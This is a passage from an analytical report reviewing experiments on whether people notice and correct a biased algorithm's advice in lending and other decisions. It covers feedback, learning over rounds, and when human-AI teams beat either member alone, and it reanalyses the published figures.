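Some of the extra editing had little to do with Turkish applicants. For the manager's job, one German applicant had an equally qualified counterpart who was also German. People with the biased version lowered this applicant's score by 14 points, while people with the unbiased version lowered it by 8. Those with the biased version may simply have trusted the scores less. Here too, the biased algorithm was less accurate, because a score that is ten points too low is an error.

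The study also found that people with a more negative attitude towards Turkish people were more likely to miss the bias. Luong and colleagues could not have found this because their experiment used neutral colours.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, separated bias from inaccuracy. They had 120 people watch moving dots for a second and estimate what percentage were moving from left to right. After some practice alone, each person did 30 trials with each of three algorithms. The accurate algorithm always gave the correct answer. The biased one's estimates were about 25 percentage points too high on average. The noisy one made random errors in both directions, matched in size to the biased algorithm's errors.

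Participants gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so they could not copy it. With the biased algorithm, their estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 points when they worked alone and 1.2 points with the noisy algorithm. They did not report being influenced significantly more by the biased algorithm than by the noisy one (p = 0.11). They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them most, although by the researchers' measures the biased one had changed their answers just as much.

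With the amount of error held equal, people picked up some of the biased algorithm's skew and were mostly unaware of it, the reverse of what implicit detection would predict. In a follow-up, 50 people worked with only the biased algorithm over five blocks of trials. Their shift toward its bias averaged 5 points and grew by about one point per block.

The effect was small compared with the 25-point bias. The task also involved no groups of people, so participants had no reason to look for unfairness, and they were not paid to catch the algorithm's errors, unlike participants in Luong and colleagues' study. Still, the result counts against the idea that people have a general, unconscious sense for skewed advice.

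### Helping people to notice

If people seldom notice a bias unaided, an employer could pay them to look for it. In *Bias in Algorithm‐Assisted Decision‐Making*, Li and Fan ran two experiments with real-world data in which they paid people to identify and correct biased predictions. In the first, participants offered this payment made less biased decisions than a control group and were just as accurate. The second compared this payment with payment for accuracy. How much better the bias payment worked depended on the participant's need for cognition, a personality trait reflecting how motivated someone is to think hard. People high in this trait reduced the bias more.

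The bonus in the loan experiment rewarded accuracy, yet a separate payment for finding bias still made some difference for people who like to think hard. This suggests that paying for accuracy is not enough to make everyone look for bias. The separate payment also told people that there was bias to find, so Li and Fan's result is more about how well people search after a hint than about whether they would have become suspicious without one.

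Another approach is to tell people about the bias. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* with 350 people in the United States, who predicted whether borrowers on the lending site Prosper would repay on time. The researchers gave each real borrower an invented gender and trained a model on data they had skewed against women. Some participants saw the borrower's gender, while others saw only an invented university, which could reveal gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time.

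Participants judged ten applicants, received information about the bias, then judged ten more. Throughout, some also saw a chart of how much each detail of an application counted for or against the borrower. Goyal and colleagues measured the fairness of decisions by dividing the women's approval rate by the men's. This ratio was about 0.67 for the model alone. The table lists the significant changes.

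| What participants received | Gender visible: view of the AI | Gender visible: decisions | Only university visible: view of the AI | Only university visible: decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart, compared with no chart | Less fair | Less fair | No change | Less fair |
| Told of the bias, no chart | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Told of the bias and which universities indicated gender, no chart | Not tested | Not tested | Less fair | No change |
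| Told of the bias, with chart | No change | No change | Less fair | Fairer |
| Told of the bias and which universities indicated gender, with chart | Not tested | Not tested | Less fair | Fairer |

Noticing the bias did not lead people to correct it. People who could see from the chart that gender counted against women rated the model as less fair, but approved fewer women than people without the chart. People who learned which universities indicated gender, but had no chart, also noticed the unfairness but made much the same decisions as before. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these people knew the model was biased but could not tell which predictions to overturn.

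Telling people about the bias made their decisions fairer only when they also had a chart, mostly by undoing the harm the chart had done. People given both recognised the bias more often than people given neither, but their decisions were no fairer. Some participants saw no reason to act on what they knew, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to." Others could not remember which colleges admitted only women.

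The teams made fairer decisions than the model alone in every version of the task, including those in which people noticed nothing. Comparing the teams only with the model would therefore have made every version look like a success. Teams would also be fairer than the model if people's own judgments simply diluted its bias.

Participants saw only ten applicants after receiving the explicit information, so the experiment gives some idea of how quickly people can act on it, but less evidence about detection over time. Fairness improved, but Goyal and colleagues estimated that accuracy fell by about 1% among people who had the chart and then learned which universities indicated gender. These people also approved more borrowers who were likely to repay late.

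### Charts of an AI's bias

In the parole experiment in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, people made fairer decisions when a chart showed them how biased the AI was. The details make this result much weaker than it first seemed.

The 48 participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's advice, and 32 with the advice and the chart. The researchers calculated each participant's gap between groups, such as the difference in accuracy between Black and white candidates, and ignored which group it favoured. This gap is never negative, so chance alone makes it larger when it is based on fewer decisions.

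The size of this effect can be estimated from the participants' accuracy, which was about 60% in all three conditions. If they had no bias, chance alone would produce average accuracy gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions (an unsourced estimate). The measured gaps were 27, 17 and 11 points between ethnic groups and 24, 17 and 11 points between men and women. The whole improvement could therefore come from counting more decisions. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

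The AI's advice had no real bias for participants to find either. The researchers balanced it across ethnicity, sex and whether the candidate had gone on to reoffend, so it contained no useful information. They chose the charts' figures at random, with half showing a high bias and half a low one. Participants agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, which was not a significant difference. The researchers say they cannot explain why the chart would have made decisions fairer.

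One result gives some evidence about whether people can detect bias. When the researchers asked participants what a chart showed, 65% of answers were correct about the size of the bias and 60% about which group it disadvantaged. Participants got these scores even though they had watched a video explaining the chart and the answer was on the screen. A loan officer who has to work out the same thing from a list of outcomes has a much harder task.

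### Seeing bias in algorithms and in oneself

People may suspect bias in an algorithm more readily than in themselves. According to Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*, researchers asked people how likely they were to rent fictional properties whose hosts had distinctively African American or white names. The researchers then explained how a host's race might bias such ratings, and asked people to judge from 1 to 7 how likely it was that bias had influenced a set of ratings. Some people knew the ratings were their own, while others saw their own ratings but believed they came from an algorithm or another person.

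In a final experiment, people could correct the ratings. Morewedge, one of the researchers, reports that people made more corrections when they thought the ratings came from an algorithm, because they believed those ratings were more biased. These corrections made the ratings less biased.

This is somewhat encouraging for human oversight, because overseers judge an algorithm rather than themselves. But the ratings were identical under both labels, so only the label could have changed people's judgments. People would presumably be suspicious of an unbiased algorithm too. The researchers had also just told everyone how race might affect the ratings. In the loan experiment, nobody mentioned bias, and participants mildly agreed that the AI was even-handed.

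People need more help to recognise their own bias. In *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, only 19 of the 49 people who received guidance on adjusting their criteria could name a specific bias of their own, such as one about occupation or education, even though the system was built to point it out.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Comparing the biased predictor with an equally inaccurate but unbiased one would remove the main confound in the loan experiment. For each colour, the unbiased predictor would wrongly reject ten good loans and wrongly approve ten bad ones. It would be right 60% of the time, like the biased one, so participants would on average see the same accuracy on the results page, and copying either predictor would earn the same $4 bonus. If participants still trusted the biased predictor less, the reason would have to be the pattern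 of its errors.

The researchers would then have to count overrides by colour and choose carefully which ones to count. The participant in the dilution example follows the AI on a quarter of loans and is otherwise right 73% of the time. She would overturn about 55% of the AI's wrong rejections and 20% of its correct ones, whatever the applicant's colour. Because more of the AI's rejections of Purple applicants are wrong, she would overturn 35% of those and 32% of its rejections of Orange applicants. Her overrides would seem to favour Purple applicants slightly even though she had not noticed the bias.

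The fair comparison is therefore between good Purple loans and good Orange loans that the AI rejected. Participants who had not detected the bias would overturn these rejections equally often if the loans looked equally good on paper, which the researchers could check in the group with the even-handed predictor. Participants who had detected it, consciously or not, would overturn more of the Purple rejections. With the biased predictor, 35 people would make 525 such decisions about Purple loans and 175 about Orange loans. The standard error of the difference would be at least 4 points, so this sample could reveal detection only if it changed the override rates by about ten points. These figures do not come from a source. The researchers could also ask participants at the end which colour, if any, the AI had favoured, because asking only whether it treated everyone equally would not show which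 group they thought it favoured.

Luong and colleagues could use the decisions they already recorded to count how often participants overrode the predictor on good loans of each colour. They would need a new experiment only to test a predictor that is as inaccurate as the biased one but treats the colours equally.

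## Whether the teams improved by learning, and which benchmarks they beat

The best evidence that people learned in the loan experiment is that teams did worse than the AI over the first five rounds and better over the last five. But each round had ten new loans, and the later loans may have suited people better.

### The same loans in the same round

Luong and colleagues do not say whether each participant saw the 100 loans in a different order, but their results suggest that everyone saw the same ten loans in the same round. The gap in false positive rates can't be calculated for a round with no good loans of one colour, so that round is left out of the analysis. If the order had differed between participants, I estimate that about 60 of the 630 observations would be missing, in different rounds for different people. The analysis instead lacks exactly 126, which are rounds five and eight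 for all 63 participants.

The table shows how much the rounds differed, using the regressions' estimates for teams with the unbiased AI. Each estimate is the regression's constant plus that round's effect. A positive gap means bias against Purple.

| Round | Profit of the average team | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,500 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 2 | −$8,600 | −0.10 | −0.33 |
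| 3 | −$14,400 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| 4 | −$34,000 | −0.14 | 0.24 |
| 5 | −$21,900 | – | −0.21 |
| 6 | −$21,800 | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| 7 | $5,000 | −0.12 | 0.37 |
| 8 | −$33,800 | – | 0.26 |
| 9 | −$25,300 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| 10 | −$18,400 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

In the regressions, the estimated profit of teams with the biased AI was about $5,800 lower in every round, and their estimated gaps were 8 and 10 points higher. The regressions use a constant difference across rounds, so they cannot show whether the biased AI's influence faded.

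Profit fell by almost $39,000 between rounds seven and eight. Participants would not have forgotten how to lend in a few minutes, so the loans must explain most of the drop. The round accounts for about half of the variation in profit, the choice of AI for 2.5%, and participants' characteristics for 2%.

### What changed between the two halves

Judging by the round effects, the teams' own profit averaged about $3,400 a round less in the second half than in the first. Teams with the biased AI gained about $6,200 a round relative to it, so the AI's own profit must have fallen by roughly $9,500. These figures are this report's own calculations, and they assume that profit fell by the same amount for teams with either AI. The improvement that Luong and colleagues report is that the teams' profit fell less than the AI's.

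They measured profit relative to the AI to remove the influence of its advice on the teams' results, but subtracting the AI's profit does not remove it. A team that follows the AI on only some loans suffers only part of the loss when the AI has a bad round. Its relative profit therefore rises when the AI does badly and falls when the AI does well, even if the team learns nothing.

Teams with either AI approved almost the same number of good loans, about 3.6 a round. Teams with the biased AI approved about 1.65 bad loans a round, compared with about 1.2 for the other teams, and lost about $5,800 more. Dividing that extra loss by the extra 0.45 of a bad loan gives a cost of roughly $12,500 for each bad loan approved.

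The biased AI approved 20 bad loans in all. Suppose eight of them came up in the first half and twelve in the second. A split at least that uneven would occur nearly half the time if the researchers shuffled the loans once and gave everyone the same order. Suppose also that, in both halves, the team takes the AI's answer on a quarter of loans and gets 27% of the rest wrong using its own judgement. These rates fitted the teams' average accuracy in the dilution calculation.

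| | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans the AI approves | 8 | 12 |
| Bad loans the team approves | 7 | 8 |
| Team's advantage over the AI, per round | $2,500 | $10,000 |

This team gains $7,500 a round on the AI, which is more than the real teams gained. The example does not match the real teams in every respect, because they were $1,600 behind the AI in the first half and only about $4,500 ahead in the second. It does show that an ordinary accident of ordering could produce an improvement of the reported size. (None of these figures comes from a source.)

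Luong and colleagues report that the improvement was highly significant (p < 0.001), which means that participants' margins over the AI changed consistently between these two sets of 50 loans. This does not show whether the same change would appear with other loans. For that question, the sample is ten rounds, five early and five late, however many students took part. The teams' profit varied so much between rounds that, if we treat the rounds as the sample, the standard error of the difference between the halves is about $8,800 (our own calculation). Subtracting the AI's profit would remove some of this noise, because the AI judged the same loans, but Luong and colleagues do not report the AI's profit for each round, so we cannot tell how much.

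Comparing blocks of rounds is standard practice in experimental economics, as they point out. It works well when every round poses the same problem, since only the players' experience changes, but less well when every round has different loans.

The error-rate gaps raise the same difficulty. Luong and colleagues do not tabulate a trend in bias for teams with the biased AI, but they report round effects for all teams combined. For teams with the unbiased AI, the average false positive gap went from −0.04 in the first half to 0.17 in the second, and the average false negative gap went from −0.05 to 0.16, so their decisions became more biased against Purple. This is poor evidence that people learned to discriminate, because round ten alone accounts for about three-quarters of the change in false positives and the mix of loans could explain the rest. The results also give little support to the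 idea that they learned to be fairer. Luong and colleagues found that the teams' advantage over the AI in both gaps was larger in the last five rounds. If the teams' own gaps were also larger in those rounds, the AI's must have grown even more.

Participants may still have learned. If the later loans were harder to judge, people could have become better loan officers and still lost more money. The published figures are equally consistent with that explanation and with no learning.

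### How to separate learning from the order of cases

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the loans separately for each participant. Each loan would then come up early for some people and late for others, so the researchers could compare early and late decisions about the same loan. This design needs no extra participants, but the researchers would have to run the experiment again.

The existing data could answer part of the question, because participants decided on each loan before they saw the advice. Participants could learn at least two skills: reading loan applications, which would improve their initial decisions, and using the AI, which would lead them to switch to its answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Luong and colleagues could calculate the accuracy of initial decisions and both switching rates for every round.

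They could also compare the two versions of the experiment. If the biased-AI group and the unbiased-AI group judged the same ten loans in round eight, any difference between their initial decisions in that round cannot be due to the loans. If the difference grew over the rounds, that would be good evidence that working with one AI rather than the other had changed how people judged applicants. The change might be for the worse, since people can pick up an AI's errors and repeat them in decisions they make without it. For the same reason, only the initial decisions in round one show how people judge loans when no AI has influenced them.

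How often participants switch to the AI's answer would also help separate two kinds of learning that look alike in the profit figures. A participant who comes to distrust the AI in general switches less often whether it is right or wrong, while one who learns where it goes wrong switches less often only when it is wrong. Both would rely less on a predictor that is right 60% of the time, and both might earn more as a result.

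### Measuring the effect of repeated exposure

A more ambitious remedy is to vary how long people have worked with the AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, explain how to do this in a randomised trial. Their work is statistical theory and simulation, aimed mainly at medicine, and includes no new experiment on people. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with the possibility that people change as they use an algorithm.

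They define four effects, each comparing people at the same point in a trial. For the last round of a ten-round loan experiment, the effects would be as follows.

| Effect | People who had the AI in | Compared with people who had the AI in |
|---|---|---|
| Global | all ten rounds | no round |
| Immediate | round ten only | no round |
| Habituation | all ten rounds | round ten only |
| Skilling | rounds one to nine, but not ten | no round |

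The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. If biased advice misleads people at first and they then learn to handle it, the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive. If people gain from the AI at first but come to follow it blindly or start ignoring it, the signs are reversed. The skilling effect measures whether people decide better or worse once the AI is gone, so it would show whether they had inherited its bias.

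All four comparisons are between people who judge loans in the same round, so the difficulty of that round's loans cancels out. The comparison between early and late rounds has no such protection. Wang and Baiocchi show that the change in the global effect between the first round and round t is

τₜ − τ₁ = (δₜ − δ₁) + Δₜ

where τ is the global effect, δ the immediate effect and Δ the habituation effect. The part in brackets covers everything that changes for reasons other than exposure to the AI, such as a different mix of cases or more practice at the task. Only Δ is the effect of having worked with the AI. The loan experiment cannot estimate any of these terms, because everyone had the AI in every round.

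Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design to estimate all four effects at every point. Some people always have the algorithm, some never do, some receive it at a randomly chosen point, and some lose it at a randomly chosen point. With ten rounds, this makes 20 groups. By their formula, the best way to divide the loan experiment's 72 participants would put three to six people in each group (this report's own calculation), which is far too few to learn much.

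A smaller version of the experiment could measure the four effects in round ten with only four groups: people who have the AI throughout, people who never have it, people who get it only in round ten, and people who lose it in round ten. Luong and colleagues could run this with the same loans and pay. Each person would supply only ten decisions to the main comparison, so they would still need several hundred participants, or several rounds at the end instead of one.

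A common alternative is to decide at random, for each case, whether to show the algorithm's advice. This uses participants efficiently, but the unassisted decisions come from people who have already seen the algorithm's advice, so they are a poor guide to how people who have never seen it would decide. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error for a simple model in which people gradually learn to agree with the algorithm when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. If long exposure improves decisions by 20 percentage points and half the cases come with advice, a long trial would understate the algorithm's benefit by about 10 points. The double wedge design avoids this error but gives noisier estimates. In their simulations of people who learn in this way, it was more accurate overall with at least about 260 decision-makers when learning was half as strong as in that example, and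 with at least about 1,250 when it was a quarter as strong.

Even a large trial of this kind would not explain why people changed. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing participants afterwards, because a benefit that shrinks over time could mean that people increasingly over-rely on the AI or that they increasingly ignore it. In the loan experiment, a growing benefit (a positive habituation effect) could likewise mean that people had noticed the discrimination against Purple, or only that they had stopped paying attention to an AI that gave bad advice.

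### Early experience without results

One large experiment did vary people's early experience and hold the later cases constant. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers in the United States checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. For the first three tables, the AI's figures were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then checked the same seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

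People whose AI got the first three figures wrong missed about as many errors in the next seven as people whose AI got the first three right. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI that three cases could not shift, or that they may have judged each table afresh.

Participants do not seem to have been told whether their answers were right, so the result fits the chatbot experiments in which an AI's record mattered only when students found out the answers. They had some chance to check for themselves, because the correct figure was usually in the table in front of them. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. They would learn nothing from three early mistakes if they did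 not notice them.

The experiment therefore counts against one part of the optimistic view, that people improve simply by using an AI repeatedly. It is much weaker evidence about people who get results after every round, as the students in the loan experiment did. The experiment was also short, and Beck and colleagues could not look for a trend over the seven later tables because their software did not record the order in which each person saw them. It also had no group that worked without AI suggestions.

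They also offered half the participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no effect on accuracy. It was small and few people could win it, whereas the loan experiment paid for every correct decision. The result is therefore weak evidence against paying for accuracy, but it doesn't support the idea that money makes people look more carefully.

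Participants' existing attitudes toward AI did predict performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of them answered questions about AI and automation. Those with a lower opinion of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. In the loan experiment, some participants may likewise have overridden the AI from the start because they distrusted it. Comparing each person's early and late decisions would distinguish them from people whose trust fell during the session.

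### How the teams compare with simple rules

Luong and colleagues write that people "outperform the biased AI", a predictor that was right 60% of the time. The next table also compares the teams with several rules that anyone could follow over the 100 loans. The bonuses in it were calculated for this report by applying the experiment's payments to each rule's errors. The teams' bonuses are approximate because they use error rates averaged over rounds.

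| Over 100 loans | Bonus | Good loans rejected | Bad loans approved | Error-rate gaps (false positive, false negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | −$10 | 0% | 100% | 0, 0 |
| Toss a coin | $0 | 50% | 50% | 0, 0 |
| Copy the biased AI | $4 | 40% | 40% | 0.40, 0.40 |
| Teams with the biased AI | about $7.30 | 28% | 33% | 0.14, 0.16 |
| Reject everything | $10 | 100% | 0% | 0, 0 |
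| Teams with the unbiased AI | about $10.10 | 27% | 24% | 0.06, 0.05 |
| Copy the unbiased AI | $12 | 20% | 20% | 0, 0 |

Teams with the biased AI clearly beat the AI, but they probably earned less than someone who rejected every application. Teams with the unbiased AI did about as well as someone who rejected every application, and worse than their own AI. The actual payments make the teams look worse. Luong and colleagues report that participants took home $10 on average, including the $5 fee, whereas someone who rejected everything would have taken home $15. These earnings are lower than the error rates imply, and the working paper does not explain the difference.

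Rejecting every applicant also produces no error-rate gap, because it wrongly refuses every good applicant of both colours and never approves a bad one. That would not be fair lending. A small gap is worth having only if errors are reasonably rare, so a team's gap needs to appear beside its error rates.

Teams with the biased AI approved fewer bad loans and rejected fewer good ones than the AI did. They also approved slightly more loans overall, about 52 in 100 compared with 50. Greater caution alone would not explain this, because it would have led them to reject more good loans. They must have been better than the AI at telling good loans from bad ones, but the students could have had this skill from the beginning rather than acquiring it during the session.

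On profit, the teams did worse than a bank that rejected every loan, which would have made $0 in each round. Teams with the biased AI lost about $22,900 a round and teams with the unbiased AI about $17,200. The reported differences between teams and AIs imply that the biased AI alone lost about $24,400 a round and the unbiased AI about $13,000 (no source gives these two figures directly), so even a predictor that was right 80% of the time lost money.

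The losses are so large because a bad loan cost the bank a lot, while a good one seems to have earned it very little. At $12,500 per bad loan, the bad loans approved by teams with the unbiased AI would have cost about $15,000 a round, most of what those teams lost. Profit therefore depended mainly on how many large bad loans a team approved, and hardly at all on whether it rejected good Purple applicants. If this estimate is roughly right, higher profit in the experiment is not evidence of fairer treatment, and these loans give little support to the argument that discrimination costs a lender money.

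Across all versions of the experiment and all ten rounds, the teams' advantage over the AI in profit was only marginally significant (p = 0.06), while their advantage in both error-rate gaps was much clearer (p < 0.001). A biased AI is easier to beat on bias than on profit. Donahue and colleagues show why with a proof about the kinds of case on which the team makes the most and the fewest errors. If the person is better than the algorithm on one of these kinds and worse on the other, the spread between the team's best and worst results cannot exceed the larger of the two members' own spreads.

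In the loan experiment, the teams' error rate was highest on bad Orange loans, at 40%, and lowest on good Orange loans, at about 20%. The AI's error rates on these were 60% and 20%. A student who got 27% of every kind of loan wrong would have done better than the AI on bad Orange loans and worse on good ones, so a team that combined the student's and the AI's predictions could not have had a larger gap between its highest and lowest error rates than the AI's 40 points. A person with no strong prejudice about the two colours is almost certain to be less biased than a predictor designed to discriminate.

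### When a team can beat both the person and the AI

Synergy is a stricter test, because the team must also beat the person working alone. Donahue and colleagues show that synergy is impossible if either the person or the algorithm is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. Each must be better than the other on some kinds of case, and the person must give more weight to whichever is better on the case at hand.

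For two kinds of case that are equally common, where the algorithm has the lower average error, they give an exact condition:

(H − A) × (w₁ + w₂) / |w₂ − w₁| < |a − h|

H and A are the average errors of the person and the algorithm. w₁ and w₂ are how much the person relies on her own judgement for each kind of case. a and h are how far the algorithm's and the person's errors on the first kind of case are above or below their own averages. The left side is small if the person and the algorithm have nearly equal average errors, or if the person's reliance on her own judgement differs greatly between the two kinds of case. The right side is large if the person and the algorithm have different strengths.

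For the hypothetical doctor who leans towards whichever is better for each kind of patient, H is 0.75, A is 0.5, and the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so the left side is 0.25 × 1 / 0.5, or 0.5. The right side is 0.4 in the version that falls just short of synergy and 0.7 in the version that achieves it.

Synergy is possible even when both members find the same cases harder, such as blurred scans. Donahue and colleagues give another example in which both make larger errors on the first kind of patient. The doctor's errors are 1.48 on the first kind and 0.02 on the second, and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47. The right side is still 0.7, and the team's average error is again 0.45, lower than either member's.

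A loan officer has an extra problem, because she does not yet know which loans are good and can vary her reliance only by the applicant's colour and the AI's advice. The biased AI was wrong 43% of the time when it rejected Purple applicants or approved Orange ones, and 33% of the time otherwise. If the students were right about 73% of the time on their own, as the dilution calculation suggested, they were wrong only 27% of the time and were better than the AI in all four categories. (The 73% is an estimate that comes from no source.)

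On that estimate, knowing exactly how the AI was biased would not have been enough to produce synergy. An officer who learned to distrust its rejections of Purple applicants and its approvals of Orange ones would still have been more accurate relying on her own judgment throughout. The AI could have helped only with loans she found difficult. If she did little better than chance on some loans, advice that was right 57% to 67% of the time would have been worth taking on those. Luong and colleagues collected the data to test whether people took the AI's advice mainly when they were unsure, and whether they were right to, since participants rated their confidence from 1 to 100 before seeing the advice.

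Pay changes the answer, because an approval was worth making only if the loan had at least a 75% chance of being good. An officer who is right 73% of the time falls just short of that when she approves a loan on her own judgement. She can get above it by approving only the loans that both she and the AI would approve. Assuming that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, this rule would earn her about $11.10, compared with $9.20 for following her own judgement, $10 for rejecting everything and $4 for copying the AI. (These calculations come from no source.)

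Judged by earnings, that would be synergy with a biased predictor. But the officer would reject about 71% of good Purple applicants and 42% of good Orange ones, a gap of 29 points, compared with 14 points for the real teams. If the estimate of the students' skill is right, learning to earn the most from the biased AI would have made them discriminate about twice as much as they did.

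## Whether real workplaces give the feedback that learning needs

The students in the loan experiment saw every outcome within minutes, whereas a real lender waits months for outcomes and never sees them for the applicants it turns away. Even if the students learned from the outcomes they saw, bank staff might not be able to.

### What a lender's records leave out

If a loan officer followed the biased predictor on all 100 loans, her records would contain the first four rows of this table. The counts come from the working paper, but the ranges in the fifth row are not taken from any source.

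| | Purple | Orange |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 15 | 35 |
| Repaid | 10 | 20 |
| Defaulted | 5 (33%) | 15 (43%) |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 35 | 15 |
| False positive rates that fit these records | 0% to 78% | 0% to 43% |
| Actual false positive rate | 60% | 20% |

The officer's records would look the same whether the 35 rejected Purple applicants were all good risks or all bad risks. The predictor would have turned away 35 of 45 good applicants, or 78%, if all 35 were good, and none if all 35 were bad.

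The only clue in the loan officer's records is that Orange borrowers default more often, and it is weak. After 100 applications, the difference is about 10 points, which is only two-thirds of its standard error. She would need about 960 applications for it to reach two standard errors. An officer who saw every outcome would need about 40 to detect a difference in false positive rates with the same confidence. (These figures were calculated for this report, not taken from a source.) Purple borrowers might also repay more often for a reason other than bias, for example if the group included more very safe applicants.

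The clue also doesn't help the officer find good Purple applicants who were refused loans. An officer who noticed the Orange defaults could become stricter with Orange applicants, which would save the bank money but wouldn't get any more of those Purple applicants a loan.

She could learn more by lending to some of the people the predictor rejects. But 30 of the 50 rejected applicants were bad risks, so on the experiment's pay scale, approving one at random would earn her 28 cents less, on average, than rejecting them. The loss would come out of her own bonus, while the bank and future applicants would benefit from what she learned.

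An officer who makes her own decisions is much better placed. Suppose she ignores the advice and is right about 73% of loans of every kind, the estimate of the students' skill from the dilution calculation. She would make about 18 good loans to each colour. If she then looked up what the predictor had advised on them, she would find that it had rejected about 11 of the 18 Purple borrowers and 4 of the 18 Orange ones, close to its true false positive rates. The difference would be 2.7 standard errors, not much less than the 3.2 that complete feedback would give her. (No source gives these figures.)

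Selective feedback hides the predictor's bias mainly from people who follow the predictor. This holds only if people's own mistakes are unrelated to the predictor's. For example, if an officer and the predictor both turn away applicants with gaps in their employment, those applicants never reach the officer's records.

Taking the advice on some loans and not on others gives a distorted picture. If she follows the predictor on a quarter of loans, about 12 of the 35 Purple applicants it rejects will get a loan anyway, and about two-thirds of those will repay. She might conclude that the predictor's "reject" is wrong two-thirds of the time for Purple applicants, when it is really wrong 43% of the time, because she lent only to the ones who looked good to her. (This is arithmetic on the same assumptions.)

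### Why learning can stall

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, analysed this problem with a mathematical model. A person supervises a machine through a long series of similar decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. She forms her own judgement of each patient, sees the machine's, and performs the biopsy if she thinks the chance of disease is high enough. She does not know whether the machine is better or worse than she is at spotting disease. If she were sure, she would follow whichever was better whenever they disagreed.

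The crucial assumption is verification bias, meaning a doctor finds out whether the machine was right, and changes her opinion of it, only when she decides to act. If she doesn't do a biopsy, she doesn't learn whether the machine was right about that patient, so her opinion of it stays the same.

Each time she acts, she updates the odds that the machine is better:

new odds = old odds × (chance that the better machine would have given this advice) / (chance that the worse machine would have given it)

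Both chances are for a patient with this patient's outcome. To see how this goes wrong, suppose that the better machine is right about 90% of patients, whether or not they are ill, the worse machine about 70%, and the doctor about 80%. (These numbers and the results that follow from them are not from De Véricourt and Gurkan, who use general symbols.) A biopsy that confirms the machine's warning multiplies the odds that it is the better machine by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. A false alarm multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or a third, so it cancels out more than four correct warnings.

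If 200 of 1,000 patients are ill and the doctor follows the better machine, she sees 180 correct warnings and 80 false alarms. Because that is only a little over two correct warnings for each false alarm, she loses trust in the machine. She misses the best evidence in its favour, the 720 healthy patients it correctly cleared, because she never biopsies them. Once her trust has fallen far enough, she goes back to her own judgement. She then sees how the machine rated the patients she picked for biopsy herself, which is a fairer test, and it does well. Her trust recovers, she follows the machine again, and the cycle repeats forever.

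The opposite error is possible when most patients are ill. If 700 of 1,000 patients need treatment and the doctor follows the worse machine, she sees 490 correct warnings and 90 false alarms. Her trust in the machine grows, although it missed 210 ill patients, whom she never examines.

| | Few cases need action | Many cases need action |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is better than the person | Her trust rises and falls forever | She learns that it is better |
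| Machine is worse than the person | She learns that it is worse | She may learn this, or may become convinced that it is better |

What counts as "few" depends on the machines. While she follows the machine, the average change per case in the logarithm of her odds is

p × a × log(a_B/a_W) + (1 − p) × f × log(f_B/f_W)

Here p is the share of cases that need action, a is the share of those cases that the machine catches, and f is the share of the other cases in which it raises a false alarm. The subscripts B and W mark the better and worse machines, and a and f without a subscript describe the machine she actually has. The first term is positive and the second is negative. With the same made-up numbers, they cancel out when p is about 33% if she has the better machine and about 65% if she has the worse one.

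The model doesn't include groups of people, but the same rule can be applied to the loan predictor. Suppose an officer uses the rule to judge whether her predictor treats Purple applicants as the unbiased one would. The unbiased predictor approves 80% of good Purple applicants and the biased one approves 40%, so each Purple borrower who repays doubles the odds that hers is unbiased. Both approve 20% of bad Purple applicants, so a default doesn't change the odds. After 100 loans, ten Purple borrowers have repaid, and she would be convinced, at odds of 1,000 to one, that a predictor designed to discriminate against Purple applicants was fair to them.

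With complete feedback, each of the 15 good Purple applicants it rejected would have cut those odds to a third, which would have settled the matter the other way. For Orange, each of the 15 defaults does the same, so she would correctly learn that the predictor was too lenient. Only an officer who already suspected that the two faults went together could infer one from the other. (This application comes from no source.)

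Missing outcomes are only part of the problem. In their appendix, de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the person would always end up with the right opinion of the machine if she also drew the correct conclusions from the cases she did not check. For instance, a loan officer who knew that half of all Purple applicants were good would have reason to doubt a predictor that approves only 30% of them. But she would need to know how often action is needed, how accurate she is, and how accurate each of the two possible machines is, and few loan officers could know that. If she gives the unchecked cases too little weight, she can again end up with the wrong opinion of the machine.

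What she learns also depends on how she uses her own judgement. If she always follows it and then checks what the machine advised, she will learn the truth, as the independent loan officer does. If she always follows the machine, she can become convinced of the wrong answer in either direction. She can also permanently reject a better machine if she gives too much weight to its mistakes.

In one version of the model, a person decides how to combine her own judgement with the machine's. She can settle into acting only when both recommend it, even if it would be best to act when either does. A lender who did this would approve only the loans that both would approve, the rule that roughly doubled the discrimination against Purple applicants in the earlier calculation.

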